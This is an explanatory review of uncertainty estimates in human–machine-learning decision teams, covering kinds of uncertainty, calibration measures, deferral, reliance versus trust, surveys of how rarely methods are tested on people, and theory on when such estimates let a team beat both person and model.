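# Uncertainty estimates in human and machine-learning teams: what has been studied and what is missing

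## What uncertainty estimates are and how a team can use them

Banks, hospitals and many other organisations use machine-learning models, programs that learn statistical patterns from past cases, to predict how new cases will turn out. Often a person still makes the decision, and the person and the model form a human-model team. Along with a prediction, a model can output an uncertainty estimate, which states how uncertain that prediction is, either in words or as a probability, a range or a set of options. The methods that produce these estimates are called uncertainty quantification.

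A loan officer reviewing an application sees a model's prediction that the applicant will repay. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, built a model for a similar task from a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 attributes each. Their random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, classified 75.7% of applicants correctly. An officer who knows this figure can expect about one prediction in four to be wrong, but she can't tell which ones. She sees "will repay" whether the model's probability was 97% or 52%, so the prediction gives her no reason to check one application more carefully than another.

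### Why a prediction can be wrong

Some of the officer's doubt is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or missing information in the case itself. For example, two applicants can have the same income, savings and credit history, and one of them later loses his job. More records of past loans would not remove this uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both main kinds of uncertainty, points out that measuring additional features can reduce it. For the officer, that could mean asking for an employment contract.

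Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a credit model assessing a customer with an extremely low income, when its training data contain few such people. The employment contract is not much help in this case, but an officer who has dealt with low-income borrowers for twenty years may have relevant knowledge that the model lacks.

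Distribution shift also creates uncertainty. It is a difference between the cases a model was trained or calibrated on and those it is used on. A bank might train its model on loans from years of steady employment and keep using it in a recession. The model's probabilities can then become inaccurate without any visible change on the screen. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, count the resulting uncertainty as a separate kind, while Bhatt and colleagues note that some researchers classify it as epistemic uncertainty.

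### Where the estimates come from

Most classifiers compute a probability for every possible answer and output the most probable one. The easiest way to provide an uncertainty estimate is to show that answer's probability too. This probability reflects aleatoric uncertainty but usually not epistemic uncertainty, so a model can output 95% for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data.

Ensembles attack that problem by brute force. Developers train several models in different ways and look at how far their predictions differ. In an illustration by Bhatt and colleagues, fifteen neural networks spread apart where training data are sparse. Bayesian methods do something similar with a single type of model: in place of one setting of the model's internal weights $w$, they keep a probability distribution over many settings, update it on the data $D$, and average the predictions for a new case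 $x$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

For neural networks nobody can compute this exactly, so practitioners approximate it, often by drawing a limited number of weight settings.

The average can hide a good deal. Suppose an ensemble has two members and both give the applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Now suppose instead that one gives 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% both times. Entropy, a measure of spread that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty, separates the two situations:

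total entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + a remainder due to their disagreement

When both members give 50%, their average entropy is 1 bit and the remainder is zero, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. When each member is certain of a different answer, their average entropy is zero and the remainder is the whole bit, which is epistemic uncertainty on the standard account.

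Two papers dispute that reading. *Position* (2025), which calls for a rethink of uncertainty quantification in language-model agents, describes a case where only two candidate models remain, each completely certain of its prediction. Epistemic uncertainty can then be at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but it is close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models remain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the line between the kinds of uncertainty depends on the model one starts from. A coin toss is chance to most of us, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance.

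*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet cannot be removed by any amount of data from the setting where the model works, although a single observation of a different kind would remove it. A bank that learns outcomes only for the loans it grants is in a similar position. It would learn little about the applicants it always refuses from another ten thousand granted loans, and more from lending to a few of those applicants. So "reducible" has to mean reducible by a particular kind of data. The labels still give the officer a rough guide to what to do next, but she shouldn't expect two methods to split the uncertainty in the same way.

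Language models, which produce text, need methods of their own. Devic and colleagues describe several:

- put the same question to the model repeatedly and measure how consistent the answers are;
- prompt the model to state its confidence;
- take the probabilities that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer, and adjust them afterwards.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Other methods output a prediction set, a list of possible answers that is longer when the model's uncertainty is higher.

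Repeated sampling works for ordinary classifiers too. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each applicant, ran them all through the random forest, and took the range that held 95% of the resulting probabilities. They then used the true outcomes to check how good the estimates were before showing them to anyone. They say that without those outcomes the approach would be "reckless and naive". A bank doesn't know the outcome of a loan it is still deciding on, so this procedure tests what good estimates can do for people, but not whether a bank could get estimates that good.

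### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 40 predictions a 65% chance of being right and 26 turn out right, it is calibrated at that level, because 26/40 = 0.65. If only 20 turn out right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this check to all $N$ predictions. It sorts them into bins $B_s$ by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and weights each gap by the size of the bin:

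$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

The Brier score works case by case. For a yes-or-no outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not, and a stated probability $p_i$ of repayment, it is the average squared miss:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better on both measures, but they reward different things. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 70 will repay, and three models:

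| Model's stated probability of repayment | What happens | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 70 of 100 repay | 0 | 0.210 |
| 90% for 60 applicants, 40% for the other 40 | 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 repay | 0 | 0.150 |
| 100% for the same 60, 40% for the other 40 | 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 repay | 0.06 | 0.156 |

The model that gives everyone 70%, the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but useless to the officer, because she can't use it to decide which application deserves the extra hour. The model that assigns 100% to 60 people is overconfident, but she would be much better off with it. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect ECE by predicting the base rate for every input, which is why researchers usually report calibration alongside accuracy, or use a score like Brier's that depends on both.

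Calibration also always depends on the set of cases. A model that was well calibrated on last year's applicants can be poorly calibrated on this year's if the applicants have changed. Even good calibration on the right cases may not be enough for a person to use an uncertainty estimate well, as the theory of how people combine these estimates with their own confidence suggests.

### Showing, deferring, combining

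The most direct way to use an estimate is to show it to the officer and let her decide. Marusich and colleagues cite several studies from outside machine learning, on weather forecasting, in which people made better decisions with a calibrated probability of rain than with a plain forecast of rain or no rain.

With deferral, a rule determines which cases a person decides. The system handles the cases where its uncertainty is low and hands over the rest. Bhatt and colleagues describe a diagnostic system that calls in a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Deferral depends heavily on calibration, because an underconfident system sends the doctor many cases it would have gotten right, and an overconfident one acts on predictions it should have passed on.

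A team can set such a threshold by comparing how bad the possible errors are, but only if the system gives a probability rather than just a label. In another of their examples, missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, reporting "healthy" has an expected loss of $100p$ and reporting "cancer" has one of $1-p$, so the system should report cancer whenever $p$ exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

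The remaining option is to combine both judgements with a formula. Suppose half of all applicants like this one repay, the officer puts the chance at 60% and the model at 80%. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent given the true outcome, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 4 = 6, a probability of about 86%. But if the same misleading payslip raised both estimates, the second opinion adds little and 86% is too high. The Bayesian framework of Steyvers and colleagues (2022) handles this kind of overlap. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises the best way to combine the two as depending on how well calibrated their confidence is and how far their skills correlate.

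*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) distinguishes ways of using an estimate by whose judgement enters the final decision. Under deferral, either the person or the model gives the final answer, so the design problem is choosing which of them decides each case. When the officer sees the estimate, or a formula merges the two opinions, both judgements enter the decision, and the officer or the formula has to weigh them.

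### Reliance is not trust

If the officer does the weighing, the result depends on her reliance, meaning how far her decision follows the model. Reliance is appropriate when she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An officer who accepts everything from a 90%-accurate model will do well on average, but she is not distinguishing good advice from bad.

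Researchers measure reliance from behaviour. They can count how often people switch to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. For numerical judgements they use weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's figure, divided by the gap between that figure and the person's first estimate. If the officer starts at 60%, sees the model's 80% and settles on 70%, her weight of advice is 0.5.

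Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that using trust and reliance as stand-ins for each other risks false conclusions in both directions. They cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. In interviews and think-aloud sessions, the students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily.

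Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, measured reliance and trust in the same experiment. They asked 112 online participants to guess whether a person earned more than $100,000, with help from a decision-tree model that was right on 75% of the cases shown. After each trial, participants rated how much they had relied on the model and how much they trusted its prediction. On trials where people switched to the model's answer, reliance ratings were 33.11% higher than on other trials, while trust ratings were only 5.51% higher. Both ratings are self-reported, and the paper presents the comparison as a qualitative pattern, without a significance test. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, the person reported little reliance, so agreement can be coincidental. Finding that uncertainty estimates raise trust therefore does not show that they affect decisions.

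### Two standards for a team

Team performance has to be judged separately from reliance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use two standards. Human augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Complementarity, which they call synergy, means that the team does better than either the person or the model alone.

One experiment in their review of studies published between 2020 and mid-2023 shows how augmentation can occur without complementarity. It used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy for several classification tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the model 73% and the team 69%. That is a large augmentation of 14 points, but anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the model alone. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the model 73% and the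 team 90%, which is complementarity because the team beat both. Augmentation is still the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Otherwise, as Vaccaro and colleagues say, one would just use the better of the human and the model.

An uncertainty estimate could help a team reach complementarity by helping the person decide when to overrule the model. Suppose that of 100 loan applications the officer and the model both get 58 right, the model alone gets 18 right, the officer alone gets 12 right, and both get 12 wrong. The model scores 76 and the officer 70. If the officer keeps her answer whenever the two agree, the team's score depends entirely on the 30 disagreements. (When there are more than two possible answers, the team has some extra room to improve because, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes, it can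 settle on an option that neither party first proposed.) Augmentation, or beating the officer's own score, takes 13 of the 30, which she can reach by following the model every time. Complementarity, or beating both scores, takes 19, so she has to overrule the model in some cases and be right in most of them. The estimate helps her do that if the model's confidence tends to be lower on the 12 applications that she alone would get right than on the 18 that she would get wrong.

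## How little has been studied, and why

Many researchers say that hardly anyone has tested whether uncertainty estimates help people decide when to overrule a model. Several literature reviews make it possible to check this claim, because they record what experimenters showed participants or how developers tested new methods.

### What experimenters showed people

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed experiments in which people made decisions with a model's help. They searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of conferences on human-computer interaction and language processing, followed up the references, and recorded every kind of help that participants received. Their table lists 14 papers under model uncertainty and 30 under local feature importance, which shows how much each input contributed to one prediction. For example, a loan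 officer might see that an applicant's savings raised the predicted chance of repayment and a short employment history lowered it. Other explanations of single predictions include rules, similar past cases and the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Together with local feature importance, these appear in 43 different papers, about three for every paper on uncertainty.

Fourteen papers is still a fair number. Lai and colleagues say their collection has over 80 papers in one place and over 100 in another, so roughly one study in six or seven gave participants some kind of uncertainty estimate. But nine of the 14 also explained the prediction, so only five showed uncertainty without an explanation, compared with 34 that showed an explanation without uncertainty.

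Twelve of the 14 papers studied the same kind of estimate, a confidence score for a classification. In two of those 12, the researchers made up the scores so that they could control what participants saw. Of the other two papers, one flagged low-confidence suggestions to people annotating clinical notes, and the other showed the spread of possible prices for an apartment around the predicted price.

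Lai and colleagues also found little discussion of whether the scores were calibrated, or whether participants could make sense of them. Without knowing the calibration, a reader can't tell whether participants who ignored a score were wasting good information or had noticed that the score was often wrong. Studies that showed participants a score also did not necessarily compare them with people who had the same system without it, a comparison that would isolate the score's effect.

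A later review covers more years but is less useful for counting uncertainty estimates, because it groups them with explanations and alternative answers as "further information". *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2024) analysed 105 articles from 2013 to June 2023 and found 131 different sequences of interaction. In 67 sequences the person saw the case and the model's prediction together, and 81% of these added further information to the prediction. In another 28 the person judged the case before seeing the prediction, and 68% of these added further information.

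In the same review, only nine of the 131 sequences included any delegation, and in some of those the person handed the decision to the model. In one more case, the final verdict was the average of two independent answers. Gomez and colleagues left out purely technical papers, so there may be many deferral algorithms they didn't count, but they found that experiments with people rarely include one.

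### How developers tested their methods

People who develop uncertainty methods for language models test much less often whether their methods help users. Devic and colleagues analysed 40 papers on such methods, drawn from two earlier surveys. They considered only methods whose stated purpose is to improve users' decisions, so it is fair to expect the developers to have checked whether those decisions improved.

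Devic and colleagues checked whether papers included a human uplift study, which compares three groups: people who get a model's advice with an uncertainty estimate, people who get the advice alone, and people who get no advice. They published annotations for 37 of the papers, and 34 of these are marked "No". The only clear "Yes" is for a study in which annotators accepted or rejected a model's answers. Another paper, on the meaning of words like "maybe" and "likely", included some testing on humans, and the question did not apply to the last paper.

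The developers instead used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Devic and colleagues examined the 22 benchmarks that appeared in at least two of the papers. They took their criteria from earlier work on evaluating explanations. Under those criteria, a benchmark is suitable for studying reliance only if it meets the first three conditions below.

| Condition | Benchmarks that meet it, out of 22 |
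|---|---|
| 1. It relates to a real task for which someone might ask a language model for help | 6 |
| 2. It meets condition 1 and its questions resemble what people would really ask | 5 |
| 3. People find it hard, or it takes them notable effort | 9 |
| Conditions 1, 2 and 3 together | 2 |
| Bad decisions on it could have undesirable consequences | 0 |
| It contains aleatoric uncertainty on purpose | 1 |

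The two suitable benchmarks, Natural Questions and NQ-Open, contain questions that people typed into Google. By contrast, developers tested on TriviaQA, a set of niche quiz questions, in 18 of the 37 annotated papers. Devic and colleagues point out that hardly anyone needs a model's help with a trivia question except in a contest, where the rules would forbid it. GSM8K, another popular benchmark, contains grade-school maths problems that most users can solve without help. Some of these judgements are debatable (for example, two of the 22 benchmarks consist of medical questions, and those also fail the test on consequences), but reclassifying one or two benchmarks would not change the overall conclusion.

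The benchmarks also differ from ordinary use in their format. Fifteen of the 22 are multiple-choice or ask the model to pick from a fixed set of categories. A user who asks an open question doesn't supply a list guaranteed to contain the right answer.

Benchmarks with one correct answer per question lack aleatoric uncertainty, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use these methods on decisions like loans, where applicants with the same records can have different outcomes. A method can do well on such a benchmark by separating what the model knows from what it doesn't, and still give poor probabilities when the outcome depends on chance. Cruz and colleagues built a dataset called FolkTexts from US census records, in which many people share the same recorded features but differ in the outcome. Devic and colleagues report that some methods of getting probabilities from a language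 model did not perform well on it.

Distribution shift has been studied more than human uplift. Nineteen of the methods were supervised, meaning that they learn some of their settings from examples with known answers, so they can be less reliable when users' questions differ from those examples. Developers had tested ten of the 19 under this kind of shift, while only three of the 37 papers included a human uplift study.

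These figures cover the papers that introduced or evaluated the methods, up to early 2025. Other researchers can test a method on people later, and some have done so with language models. But the annotations show that developers usually publish methods for helping users without first finding out whether the methods help them.

### Which uncertainty, and whose

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 papers that build uncertainty estimates into explanations of a model's predictions. Such an explanation might show a loan officer how much an applicant's savings affected the prediction, with a range for that effect. The survey found that most evaluations measured properties of the model, such as its accuracy or how stable its explanations were. Only a few considered users, even though explanations are meant for people.

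Distinguishing kinds of uncertainty is fairly common in these papers. In the survey's table, 19 of the 46 deal with both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, 13 with epistemic only and four with aleatoric only, while ten leave the type unclear. This is probably more common here than in machine learning generally, because Löfström and colleagues included "epistemic uncertainty" and "aleatoric uncertainty" in their search terms. They still ask what a user should do with the distinction. It is unclear, for example, whether an officer should trust an explanation less when the model lacks knowledge or when the data are noisy. The methods can output both quantities, but only experiments with people can show whether seeing them separately leads to better decisions.

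In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and sorted them by four sources of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method and the human. They found that researchers mostly study one source at a time. For example, specialists in data quality examine missing records, and behavioural scientists examine overconfidence, but few papers trace how a missing record affects the model's estimate and then the person's decision. They also found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty affects trust, reliance and decisions.

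Every search that Förster and colleagues ran required a term for explainable or interpretable AI. The searches could easily have missed an experiment that only showed a confidence score next to a prediction and never mentioned explanations. Their review is therefore good evidence about research on explanations, but weaker evidence about uncertainty displays in general.

Fewer studies examine the person's own uncertainty than the model's. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan. A loan officer who has handled a hundred similar cases and feels almost sure the applicant won't repay should probably respond differently from a new colleague who is guessing. An experimenter who records only the model's confidence and the final decision can't tell how sure the person was.

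In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to the people they work with and found that only ten model human-side uncertainty. They use the term broadly, to include uncertainty about whether someone relies on the model too much or knows the limits of their own skill. The ten works mostly model it through broad traits, self-reports or records of when people followed the model. Methods for estimating the model's uncertainty are much more developed.

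The share of the whole field that models human uncertainty could be higher or lower than 20%, because Moghaddam and Alipour did not sample at random. They chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, and stopped searching when new papers no longer added a category to their classification. It is still striking that 40 of these works don't model human uncertainty, because they are about adaptive collaboration, where a system has a clear reason to keep track of how sure its user is.

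Enough experiments have shown participants a confidence score that Vaccaro and colleagues could pool the results. The complaint that uncertainty estimates are neglected is therefore too broad if it means that participants never see them. It is much stronger for estimates whose calibration the experimenters have checked, for separate displays of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and for the participant's own confidence.

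### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons for these gaps, but nobody seems to have tested these explanations directly. The reviews often document a practice well without showing that it caused the gaps.

The best-documented practice is judging methods by their scores. Sixteen of the papers that Devic and colleagues analysed used ECE, and many used AUROC, which measures how well an estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones. This shortcut would be sensible if a lower ECE reliably led to better decisions. Researchers in language processing have checked similar scores against human judgements. They found that ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries, correlated with those judgements, but that BLEU, a similar score for translations, sometimes correlated poorly, which led people to develop new measures. Devic and colleagues say that uncertainty research needs the same kind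 of check, and warn that the field risks "flying blind" without it.

ECE can also be unstable, because it depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might be 49% confident in 50 answers, all of them right, and 51% confident in another 50, all of them wrong. With a bin boundary at 50%, each bin has a gap of 51 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.51. If one wider bin holds all 100 answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, and ECE is zero. Real models are rarely this extreme, but the choice of measure can still change which method looks best. One of the papers used both ECE and a smoothed version that needs no bins, and the methods ranked differently on the two. Devic and colleagues recommend the smoothed version especially for tests with fewer than 5,000 examples, and many of the papers had fewer than that.

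This evidence documents a habit of optimising scores, but the idea that the habit keeps developers from running human studies is a conjecture. The habit and the lack of human studies could have a common cause, such as developers' training or what reviewers ask for. Lai and colleagues focused their survey on language-processing conferences partly because few papers at AI conferences such as NeurIPS and AAAI included studies of people. Devic and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to accept more research on how people respond to uncertainty estimates, so that it doesn't appear only at conferences on human-computer interaction. Both points fit the idea that developers gain little from human studies, but neither measures how much that matters.

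A second proposed cause is that research on making models understandable has focused on explanations. Bhatt and colleagues made this complaint in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (first released in 2020, published at a conference in 2021). They argued that an explanation of a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for a task, so developers should also estimate and communicate uncertainty as a complementary form of transparency. The counts from Lai and colleagues support the Bhatt paper's description of the field at the time.

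It is less clear that research on explanations displaced research on uncertainty. Nine of the 14 papers in that survey that showed uncertainty also showed explanations, so interest in explanations may have brought uncertainty estimates into some experiments that would otherwise have had neither. Research combining the two has also grown since the call by Bhatt and colleagues. Of the 46 papers in the survey by Löfström and colleagues, seven date from 2020 to 2022, 11 from 2023, 22 from 2024 and six from the first months of 2025. The survey doesn't establish how many were written in response to the call. But the growth was mainly in methods, and studies of users did not grow as much, which suggests that a lack of interest in uncertainty is no longer the main problem.

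Lai and colleagues also blame the available datasets. Their list of decision tasks includes 11 papers on reoffending or bail, for which popular public datasets exist, and one on job promotion, despite the public debate about AI in hiring. They attribute the scarcity of research on human resources to a lack of data. They suspect that dataset availability also explains experiments on tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. Researchers built those datasets to see whether models could match people, so people don't need much help with the tasks. Gomez and colleagues put 20 of the 108 tasks in their later review into this generic category.

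The pattern is well documented, and the explanation is plausible for experiments with people. Researchers need true outcomes to score decisions, and public datasets, such as the loan records Marusich and colleagues used, provide them.

For language models, though, a lack of datasets is a poor explanation. Besides FolkTexts, Devic and colleagues list several datasets with intentional aleatoric uncertainty, such as ChaosNLI, which keeps many people's differing labels for the same item. Developers can already test on such data. It seems more likely that they choose TriviaQA because earlier papers used it and they want comparable results, but that is also a conjecture.

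The last suggested reason is that human studies take time and money, and professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Lai and colleagues note that participants are seldom experts, even when the task requires expertise, and that researchers use online workers for pragmatic reasons. In the review by Gomez and colleagues, 60 of 108 tasks had non-expert users. Both reviews describe who took part, but neither measured what studies cost or asked researchers why they had not run one.

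Cost probably explains the shortage of loan officers and doctors in these studies better than it explains the absence of any participants. Papantonis and Belle ran their experiment online with 112 people. A study of that size can't establish how professionals behave, but it provides much more evidence about how people behave than 34 of the 37 annotated papers do.

### Whether the groundwork should come first

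Developers of uncertainty methods could accept these counts but deny that they show a problem. Devic and colleagues consider two versions of this defence. The first is that technical measures and simple benchmarks lay essential groundwork, and complex evaluations can come later. This has some merit, because an experiment on how to display a language model's probabilities is a waste of time if those probabilities are close to random.

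They reply that a young field can settle into a direction that doesn't lead to its goal. They compare research on uncertainty estimates with research on explanations, which began as mostly technical work. The study of people became central there only after researchers found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse and that the effect depended heavily on context.

The comparison is a good warning, but it can also support doing the groundwork first, since those experiments needed working explanation methods to test. A stronger argument against waiting is that much of the groundwork already exists. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, most of the experimenters who gave participants an uncertainty estimate showed them the probability that an ordinary classifier produced. They didn't need to wait for a better uncertainty method, and developers of language-model methods can likewise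 start testing once they have a first working version.

The second defence is about speed. Benchmarks let developers compare many versions of a method quickly, and human studies would slow this down. How strong this objection is depends on what the critics are asking for, and Devic and colleagues make eight specific recommendations:

1. Use a wider range of benchmarks, including tasks beyond factual questions and without a fixed list of options.
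2. Check each benchmark against the conditions on realism, difficulty and consequences.
3. Study what uncertainty means in tasks such as writing code, summarising and planning, where an answer isn't simply right or wrong.
4. Test on data with intentional aleatoric uncertainty.
5. Test supervised methods under distribution shift.
6. Adapt findings from ordinary classifiers on human-alignment, which relates the model's confidence to the person's own.
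7. Find out how scores such as ECE and Brier relate to the performance of human-model teams.
8. Encourage more studies of how the presentation of uncertainty affects reliance.

The first five are mostly about choosing better tests and understanding what they measure. Developers could follow the fourth and fifth with existing datasets and no participants, so the slowness of human studies is not a reason to ignore those two. It is a valid objection to the last three. But the seventh could eventually save time, because if researchers found a score that predicts how well people decide, developers could go back to optimising it on their own computers with more confidence. Also, not every version of a method needs its own human study. A developer could compare twenty versions on benchmarks and test only the best two with people.

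Devic and colleagues answer the objection about speed differently, by pointing to the consequences of deploying a system that fails. Their example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that it performed poorly in use, which Devic and colleagues attribute partly to distribution shift. Clinicians and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

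The example is a strong argument for testing under distribution shift, but a weaker one for studying how people use uncertainty estimates. Wong and colleagues found the poor performance by checking the tool's predictions on hospital patients, which required no experiment with users. The clinicians' response is more relevant to human studies, but they had good reason to distrust a tool that performed badly. A tool with accurate predictions and well-calibrated estimates that still failed to improve decisions would make a stronger case for human studies, because benchmark scores alone could not reveal that failure.

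## When theory says an uncertainty estimate can help

A model's uncertainty estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still make a team perform worse when people act on them. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether 100 applicants will repay their loans. It gives 60 of its predictions a 90% chance of being right, and 54 of them are. It gives the other 40 a 65% chance, and 26 of them are right. The model is right on 80 of the 100 applicants and its calibration error is zero, so the bank decides to pass the 40 less certain cases to a loan officer.

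The bank has two officers, Dana and Omar, and each gets 70 of the 100 applications right alone. Dana does equally well on both groups, while Omar has trouble with the same applications as the model.

| Right decisions | 60 cases where the model is confident | 40 cases where it is unsure | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Dana alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Omar alone | 48 | 22 | 70 |
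| Model, with Dana on the unsure cases | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| Model, with Omar on the unsure cases | 54 | 22 | 76 |

With Dana, the team reaches 82, which beats both her and the model. With Omar, it reaches 76, which is better than Omar alone but four fewer right decisions than the model would make without him. The model and its calibration are identical in both teams, so the bank could not predict which result to expect by testing the model alone. Knowing the officers' overall accuracy would not be enough either. The bank needs to know whether an officer gets more than 65% right on the cases where the model is unsure.

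### Where the person has to be better

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, worked out general conditions for complementarity. They divide the cases into groups, so that within a group each party's expected error is the same for every case. Group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of all cases. The model's error rate there is $a_i$, the unaided person's is $h_i$, and the team gives the person's judgement a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The team's error rate in that group is then $(1-w_i)\,a_i + w_i h_i$. If the model is the better of the two on average, the team beats both when

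$$\sum_i p_i\, w_i\,(a_i - h_i) > 0$$

So the person has to make fewer errors than the model overall on the cases where her judgement carries weight. If she does worse than the model in some of those groups, her gains in the others have to outweigh the losses. In Dana's team, her judgement has a weight of 0 on the 60 confident cases and 1 on the 40 unsure ones. On the unsure cases, the model's error rate is 0.35 and Dana's is 0.30, so the sum is 0.4 × (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.02, or two extra right decisions per hundred. Omar's error rate on those cases is 0.45, so his sum is 0.4 × (0.35 − 0.45) = −0.04, or four fewer right decisions per hundred.

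Donahue and colleagues also write the condition in a second, equivalent form:

$$(H - A)\,\mathbb{E}[w] < \mathrm{Cov}(w,\ \delta_a - \delta_h)$$

Here $A$ and $H$ are the average error rates of the model and the person, and $\delta_a$ and $\delta_h$ measure how far each one's error rate in a group is above its own average. The left side is the error added by giving weight to someone who is worse overall. The right side is a covariance that measures how well the weight follows the cases that are unusually bad for the model compared with the person. For Dana, the left side is 0.04 and the covariance is 0.06. For Omar, the left side is also 0.04, but the covariance is zero because his error rate rises on the unsure cases by exactly as much as the model's does.

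A team can't achieve complementarity if one party is at least as accurate as the other in every group. Omar's team can't achieve it because the model is more accurate than he is on both the confident cases and the unsure ones. Complementarity is also impossible if the team gives the model the same weight in every group. An officer who follows the model on a random half of all cases will on average score halfway between herself and the model, however different their mistakes are. An uncertainty estimate can give her a reason to vary the weight, but it can't make her own judgments more accurate than the model's in any group.

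Sensible weights may not be enough either, if error rates vary too little between groups. In an invented example by Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade a disease from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm by 0.5. Half the patients are type X, which the algorithm grades better, and half are type Y, which the doctors grade better. The doctors weight their own judgement at 25% for type X and 75% for type Y.

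| Average error in grades (type X / type Y) | Doctors alone | Algorithm alone | Doctors using the algorithm | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates vary moderately | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Error rates vary more | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.44 / 0.46 | 0.45 |

Both rows use the same weights, but only the team in the lower row beats the algorithm's error of 0.5. A team can also do this when the doctors and the algorithm are both worse on the same type of case, such as type X, which might be patients with blurry scans. If the doctors' errors are 1.48 on type X and 0.02 on the other type, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, the team again averages 0.45. The doctors' errors differ far more between the two types than the algorithm's do.

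Complementarity can't reduce the error for every group of people being judged, compared with the unaided person. It requires a group for which the unaided person is more accurate than the model, and in this framework mixing in the model's judgement can't improve the predictions for that group. In the lower row of the table, the error for type Y patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues point out that this raises a question of fairness if the groups correlate with race or gender.

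These results also depend on how finely one divides the cases. Suppose Omar feels sure about 8 of the 40 unsure applications and gets 6 of them right, while the model gets 5. On the other 32 he does no better than a coin toss and gets 16, while the model gets 21. His total is still 22 and the model's is still 26, so if he takes over all 40, the team scores four fewer than the model alone. But if he takes over only the 8 he feels sure about, the team scores 54 + 6 + 21 = 81, one more than the model alone.

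### How calibrated confidence can mislead

An officer who sees the model's confidence has to combine it with her own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked whether calibration is enough for her to do this well. They wanted to explain why people in an earlier experiment sometimes decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

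In their set-up, the model receives some features of a case, and the person sees those and perhaps others. Before seeing the model's estimate, she has a level of confidence $h$ (such as low, medium or high) that the outcome will be positive. The model then gives its own probability $b$ of a positive outcome. She makes a yes-or-no decision and receives a payoff, which is higher when the decision matches the outcome.

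Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision maker rational if her decisions are monotone, meaning that an increase in her confidence $h$ or the model's confidence $b$, with everything else fixed, never changes her decision from yes to no. For instance, a doctor who treats a patient when she and the model both put the chance of benefit at 70% should also treat if both put it at 80%.

They prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the model is perfectly calibrated and higher confidence from the person goes with more positive outcomes, yet every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best possible one. The theorem doesn't estimate how common these situations are, and many calibrated models will not cause this problem.

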